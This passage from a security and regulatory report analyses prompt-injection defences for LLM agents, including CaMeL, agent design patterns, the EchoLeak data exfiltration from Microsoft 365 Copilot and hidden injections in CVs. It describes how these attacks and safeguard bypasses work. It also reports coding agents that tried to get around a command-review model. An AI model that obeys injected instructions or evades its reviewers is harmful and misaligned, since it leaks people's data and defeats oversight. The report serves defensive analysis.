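Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a limited coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. In Anthropic's September test of screen control, attackers succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. This is rapid progress, but outsiders keep finding gaps. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers, including Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon.

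### How CaMeL keeps a CV out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a defence that does not depend on the model recognising an attack. CaMeL builds on an earlier pattern from Simon Willison, in which one model plans and acts while another reads the untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the parts of CaMeL's design and develops it further.

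Suppose a recruiter asks the agent to score applicant 118, save the score and send her a summary. The planning model receives her request but not the CV. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with one line each to fetch the CV, extract a score and a summary, save the score, and email her the summary.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line, and only it can call tools. At the line that extracts the score, it gives the CV to a second model that has no tools. The second model may follow the instruction in the hidden sentence, but the program has no line that fetches two hundred records, and the second model cannot add one.

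The attacker can no longer choose which actions the agent takes, but he may still control the details of an action. Suppose the recruiter asks the agent to send her interview notes to the referee named in the CV. The plan is legitimate, but the applicant chose the address, and it could be his own. Willison's pattern alone would let the email go out.

CaMeL deals with this by attaching a label, called a capability, to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it. The address would be labelled "from CV 118", and the notes would be labelled as readable only by the company's staff. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy that keeps internal notes inside the company would deny this one.

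An ordinary sandbox limits what a program can reach on the computer or network. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email at all, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL tracks where an email's contents and address came from, so it can allow one email and refuse another from the same account, which an ordinary sandbox cannot do.

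### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add or reorder steps in the program. It can also stop data from reaching the wrong reader, if someone has written the right policies and the interpreter enforces them correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because some of the language's features make a program hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

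CaMeL cannot stop a sentence hidden in a CV from inflating a score, because saving a score is part of the plan. It also treats the recruiter's request as trusted, so if she pastes a CV paragraph containing the attacker's text into the request, the planning model will read that text.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77% of the legitimate tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A loss of seven percentage points is modest for many companies, but the average includes both tasks that suit the design and tasks that hardly fit it. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an attached letter requests, the planner cannot write the program without reading the letter, which the design forbids.

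*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six patterns, one of which is CaMeL's approach. In all six, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs. The last column of the table applies each pattern to the recruitment agent.

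| Pattern | How it works | What it would mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads their results | It could direct a recruiter's request to the right tool but could not score a CV |
| Plan, then execute | The model settles its tool calls before it reads outside text | A CV could not add an email, but could change what a planned email contains |
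| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | It could rank applicants, but one CV could not affect how it reads the next |
| Dual model | One model plans and acts, and another reads outside text | The planner could not respond to something unusual in a CV |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools, as in CaMeL | The program would have to anticipate every step |
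| Context minimisation | Software removes text that later steps do not need | A hidden sentence would have fewer steps to influence, but the agent would lose detail |

An agent that scores CVs loses very little usefulness under map-reduce, since a fair process treats each applicant separately anyway. A general office assistant would lose much more. The loss from separation therefore depends mainly on how fully a company can describe the agent's work in advance.

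*CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. A company could use it to check that a plan never sends free-text email after opening a CV.

Restricting an agent's tools can limit the damage from an attack, even without a full redesign. OpenAI tested its attacking model on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in the company's office. The attack made the agent cancel another customer's order and cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed. The minimum price kept the agent from giving the item away for nothing, but there was no similar limit on cancelling orders.

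A restriction also has to be hard to get around. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review risky commands and refuse them. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the review. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempt. No attacker was encouraging these agents, so an employer shouldn't rely on a fooled agent to respect a limit that software does not enforce.

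### Asking a person to approve

An approval step depends on the recruiter noticing two hundred records in an outgoing email, and experiments on agents provide little evidence of how often people notice such details. OpenAI tested a related measure, a policy that requires the model to pause and ask its user before certain actions, such as some purchases or messages. The tests used workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

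The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These figures measure how well the models follow the policy and involve no human judgement. An injection that gets a model to send records may also get it to skip approval. The approval step is much stronger if the mail server holds every message until the recruiter releases it.

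Research on older software suggests that the recruiter may release too many emails. Felt and colleagues' *Android Permissions* (2012) examined the list of permissions that Android phones used to show before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. A recruiter has more reason to read an email to an applicant than a phone user has to read such a list. But people tend to stop looking for things they almost never find, and she would see hundreds of harmless emails for each dangerous one.

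Approval is more likely to work when requests are rare and the danger is easy to see. A request reading "Send 200 applicant records to an address outside the company?" gives the recruiter a fair chance of spotting the danger, as long as ordinary software writes it rather than the compromised model.

Some developers now use software to do part of a human reviewer's job. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In browser tests of 110 scenarios with 10 attempts each, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with auto mode on, compared with 29 successes without safeguards. A classifier does not get tired as a human reviewer does, but an attacker can still study it and try to fool it.

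### Test scores and design rules

ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. An assessor applying it to a coding agent based on Opus 5 could have cited a success rate of 2.68% for Gray Swan's first attacker and 90.93% for its second. A benchmark score measures how a system performs against a particular attacker, and a later attacker may succeed more often.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This limit applies even when no attack succeeds, as in the 1,100 attempts of Anthropic's browser test. If the attempts were independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. It also covers only the attacks used, which testers had first developed against an older model.

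Supporters of testing can reply that no security test proves safety, and that buyers still need to know which product is safer. Gray Swan's contest found large differences between models that a buyer could not have seen in a design document. A rule could also be much more specific than "withstand": it could fix the number of attempts, require attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, and set a maximum success rate for each kind of harm. Someone would then have to keep the attacks up to date and partly secret, or developers would train their models to pass the test.

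A design rule, such as keeping email away from the component that reads CVs, avoids the race between attackers and defenders, because a better-worded injection will not change the configuration. The objection is that such a rule also bans useful agents, such as one that reads a customer's complaint and decides how to resolve it. Companies may also end up maintaining a separation they no longer need if developers find a way to make models reliably ignore injected instructions.

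Drafters can partly meet this objection by requiring a property rather than a particular architecture. A rule such as "Text from an outsider shall not determine which tool runs or who receives personal data" would allow CaMeL, a fixed form or a policy engine, and probably designs not yet invented. Limiting the rule to agents that can do serious harm would exempt many harmless ones. Exceptions for agents that cannot work this way are harder to write, because every vendor will be tempted to claim that its product qualifies.

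No design rule protects the applicant's score from prompt injection, so an employer who uses a model to score CVs still needs one that resists such attacks, regular tests against current attacks, and a recruiter who reads the highest-scoring CVs.

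## Two cases read against each document

An assessor can check a test score or a configuration, but which one counts depends on the document she applies. Two cases show what would satisfy each document's wording. One is EchoLeak, a real flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The other is the recruitment agent, which has two versions. The first relies on a warning and a filter, and the second separates reading from acting.

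### An email that Copilot retrieved

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office staff. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, adds whatever looks relevant to the prompt, and has a language model write the answer. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, used that search against the employee.

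The attack starts with an email from an outsider that covers many everyday office topics, so Copilot is likely to retrieve it when the employee later asks about one of them. The email also contains instructions to take the most sensitive information in the prompt and add it to the web address of an image. Copilot puts the image in its answer, her browser tries to load it, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

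Aim Labs got past four of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier meant to detect prompt injection missed the email, which never mentioned AI and read like a message to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request. Copilot normally names the documents it has used, which might have alerted the employee, but the email included an instruction not to.

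### What Microsoft fixed

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study based on published material, says that Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. In the copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw as "fully mitigated", says customers don't need to do anything, and records no exploitation. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rates it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

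Microsoft did not say in the advisory what it had changed. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside messages, and that organisations can stop it from using outside communications in some contexts. Stripping links closes the particular route Aim Labs found. Keeping outside email away from questions about internal files protects more broadly, because a stranger's instructions then never reach the prompt that contains those files.

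It is unclear whether customers could have done this before the fix. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Both statements could be true if the setting was added with the fix, though Aim Security doesn't say when it became available.

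In the entry reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, Microsoft classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component uses. That description fits the image link, which has a syntax that software can recognise, but it fits the email poorly because the email contained ordinary business English. A better link filter doesn't make the model less likely to follow instructions in the next such email. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later Copilot flaw, also fully mitigated, in almost the same words, but the description is too short to establish that prompt injection caused it.

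### Whether the AI Act would have applied

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were not in force in 2025. Once they apply, a general assistant such as Copilot will count as high-risk only if its "intended purpose" includes a use on the Act's list, such as recruitment. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

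The European Commission interprets this broadly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the marketing promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment in their marketing. On this view, Copilot would be high-risk unless all of Microsoft's material excluded uses such as scoring job applicants.

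The opposite view has good support in the Act. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", and a description that mentions only help with office work does not specify hiring. Article 25's rule for companies that turn a general assistant into a high-risk system would rarely apply if nearly every such assistant were high-risk from the start. The guidelines are also only a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the final version by the end of 2026, but even that version will not bind the courts.

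The Act's high-risk duties might therefore not have covered EchoLeak. Article 15 applies only if the product has a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, but the attack exposes an employee's mailbox whether she asks Copilot about the budget or about job applicants.

### Which clauses the design would have breached

If Article 15 had applied, the clearest breach would have been of paragraph 5, because the sender was an unauthorised third party who exploited weaknesses in the system to change its output. Microsoft's best defence would have been that the Act requires only "appropriate" solutions and that Microsoft's safeguards were what the industry recommended. Ravia agrees that the guardrails Aim Labs bypassed are considered best practice.

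Provision 5.1.2-2 of ETSI's standard raises the same problem. If withstanding an attack means that the attacker gains little, Copilot failed, because a stranger could obtain anything in the prompt. If "designed and implemented to withstand" only describes the purpose of the work, Copilot passed, because it had several safeguards. EchoLeak is a strong argument against this weaker reading, since a product that leaks confidential files to anyone who sends the right email would pass under it. Still, an assessor examining Copilot in 2024 might have approved it on either reading, because she would have seen several layers of protection and no known way through them.

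Copilot probably complied with provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions. It could read only what the employee could read, and it needed that access to answer questions about her work. It had no tool for sending email. Yet Ravia calls the attack a breach of least privilege, because an email from outside the organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it.

The two conclusions differ because the privileges are compared with different things. ETSI compares a system's access with its functions, and OWASP's 2025 remedy compared a tool's access with the current user's rights. Copilot met both tests. It failed the rule of thumb that David C passes on, which compares privileges with the rights of whoever wrote the text.

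A list of Copilot's tools would also not have shown how the data got out, because it left when the browser loaded an image. An assessor would have to ask what other software does with the model's output. Reddy and Gujral link the leak to AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", in NIST's catalogue of controls, and the retrieval of the email to AC-6, on least privilege. AC-4 fits the leak better, though each organisation decides which flows to allow. OWASP's advice to validate a model's output before another component uses it also fits. Microsoft did validate the output, but its filter had gaps.

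The researchers disagree on whether Copilot had too much agency in OWASP's sense. Reddy and Gujral apply five OWASP categories to EchoLeak, including Excessive Agency, while Ravia applies three and leaves it out. A buyer who asked for "controls against excessive agency" could have disagreed with Microsoft about whether Copilot met that requirement.

Two other ETSI provisions would have done little for Microsoft's customers. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires developers to report threats they cannot resolve. Microsoft could resolve this one, so the provision did not require it to warn customers during the roughly four months between the report and the fix, and an early warning might have helped attackers. Provision 5.4.2-1, on logging, depends on what the operator can see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research,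 called ShadowLeak, in which the outgoing request came from the provider's servers. In such a case, even an employer that kept careful logs might have no record of the request.

### Two designs for the recruitment agent

In design A, one model reads the CVs and controls an account that can open and edit every applicant's record and email any address. The vendor has told the model in the system prompt to ignore instructions in CVs, and has added a filter that rejects CVs containing suspicious phrases.

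In design B, a model without tools reads one CV at a time and fills in a form with fixed fields, including skills chosen from a list. Ordinary code checks the values, calculates a score from them and saves it. The code also uses a template to prepare each email to the applicant, and a recruiter approves the email before it goes out. The applicant chose the address, but the template contains nobody else's data.

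*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* compares several ways to screen CVs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the direct processing of raw CVs "highly vulnerable". Design A processes CVs this way and is also connected to a database and an email account. The paper's map-reduce version resembles design B.

Both designs score applicants, so both are high-risk under the AI Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft guidelines, so B's approval step does not exempt it. If B did not score applicants, it might be exempt as a searchable database under the European Commission's examples, but a hidden sentence in a CV could still falsify its entries.

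To keep the comparison about design, suppose that both vendors do all the paperwork honestly. Each includes prompt injection in its threat model, assesses the risks, tests the system, keeps logs and warns its customers. No regulator or court has ruled on either design, so the verdicts in the table are this report's reading. For the voluntary documents, "passes" means a vendor could fairly claim to follow the text.

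| Document | Design A | Design B | Evidence an assessor could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Probably fails; disputable | Passes on the theft of records; disputable on the score | Risk management file, test results against thresholds set beforehand, account permissions, reasons for rejecting a safer design |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Passes on permissions; fails 5.1.2-2 on the better reading; disputable | Passes, with some doubt about the score | Threat model, list of permissions with its risk assessment, security test reports, notices to operators, proof that the approval step works |
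| NIST AI 100-2 | Passes, in the sense that its measures are on NIST's list | Passes in the same sense | None, because the taxonomy creates no duties |
| OWASP list for language-model applications, 2026 | Goes against the advice in LLM01 and LLM03, but cannot formally fail | Passes | None by right; a buyer could ask for the tools, the accounts behind them and a record of blocked actions |
| OWASP list for agents, 2025 | Falls short of ASI02 and ASI03, but cannot formally fail | Passes, if the list applies to it | None by right; a buyer could ask for each tool's permission profile and the lifetime of its credentials |

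None of the documents in the table requires separation. NIST's taxonomy clearly accepts both designs. A third vendor could keep a single model but limit its account to the record of the applicant whose CV it is reading, and limit its email tool to fixed templates sent to that applicant. That would meet the objections to A under the AI Act, the ETSI standard and both OWASP lists without separation.

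### The case for passing design A

Design A probably fails under the AI Act because Article 9 calls for design changes before other measures wherever they are technically feasible, and design B shows that a safer design is feasible. A's vendor has two good replies.

First, feasibility depends on what the product is for. Recruiters can ask A to compare two candidates in prose, but not B. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another pattern that partly solves this. A model that has not seen the CVs writes a comparison with blanks, such as "candidate X has Y more years of experience", and ordinary software fills them in with values that isolated models extract. They acknowledge that writing good templates may take the user considerable effort, so some usefulness is still lost.

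The vendor could also reply that A works. Nearly all test attacks fail against the best current models, so the vendor could set a strict threshold, meet it and judge the remaining risk acceptable, as Article 9 allows. An authority would have to argue that even rare successes are unacceptable when a single one exposes two hundred people's records. That argument seems right for an agent with A's privileges, because the vendor could remove most of the danger by restricting two accounts, but the Act sets no numerical threshold that would settle the question.

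The vendor's reliance on the filter would be harder to defend. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested general-purpose injection detectors on real CVs they had labelled by hand. The detectors had limited success because a CV is long and the injected words are only a small part of it.

Under ETSI's standard, A's vendor can rely on the same weak reading of "withstand" under which Copilot would have passed. Provision 5.1.4-3 applies to B, because B relies on a recruiter's approval to control risk, but not to A. An assessor could therefore send B back for a confusing approval screen but would have no equivalent complaint against A.

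A's vendor can also partly defend its design by citing OWASP's lists, since input filters and instructions in the prompt are among the measures OWASP has recommended. B's model doesn't choose any actions, so B is arguably not an agent and OWASP's list for agents may not apply to it. It is more sensible to conclude that B's vendor took the principle of least agency seriously and found that the task did not need an agent.

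The evidence also differs in quality. For B, an assessor can confirm that the model's process has no database or email credentials, read the definition of the form, and try to send an email without approval. For A, she has to rely mainly on attack tests, and neither the AI Act nor ETSI's standard specifies how many attempts the testers must make or what they must know about the filter.

### What design B does not stop

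A hidden sentence in a CV can still add years of experience to the form and raise the applicant's score. Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's outputs, and the score is an output. On the strictest reading of "resilient", B also fails, as does almost any system in which a language model reads CVs and influences the score. The reference to "appropriate" solutions makes that reading unlikely, but leaves unclear how much distortion the Act allows.

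Applicants do attempt this kind of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden injections in about 1% of them, which would be about two in a pool of two hundred applicants. The share rose sharply at times in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of CVs with injections kept growing with the volume of applications.

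More than 90% of these injections contained no instructions, only hidden lists of skills, invented experience and similar material meant to make the software rate the applicant more highly. Explicit instructions therefore appeared in at most about one CV in a thousand. A filter that looks for commands, like the one in design A, would miss most of what Zhang and colleagues found, and the form in design B would accept a hidden skill as readily as a real one.

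These figures do not show how often applicants try to steal records. Zhang and colleagues were looking for applicants who promote themselves, and their detectors search for hidden text, so they could miss an instruction in visible type. Even rare theft could justify B's design, because one successful attempt harms everyone in the database, while an inflated score mainly harms the person who loses an interview to the applicant who cheated.

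Design B does limit what the cheat can do. In design A, a CV can also contain an instruction to mark down rivals, such as everyone who worked for a particular company. That wouldn't work in B, because the model reading one CV has no influence over the others.

The approval step won't catch an inflated score, because an invitation to an applicant with a false score looks like any other. The recruiter needs a check on the fields, and hireEZ now uses two detectors that could provide part of one. The first flags text that is too small or too faint to see, then uses a language model to assess whether someone hid it deliberately. The second compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it. Either could find white type on a white background.

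An applicant can avoid both by putting the same false claims in ordinary black type, but a recruiter can then read them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the user which part of a CV supports each value. B's code could require the model to quote a passage for every field, then check that the passage appears in the visible text. A recruiter who saw "12 years" next to a passage about a summer job would know to read that CV in full.
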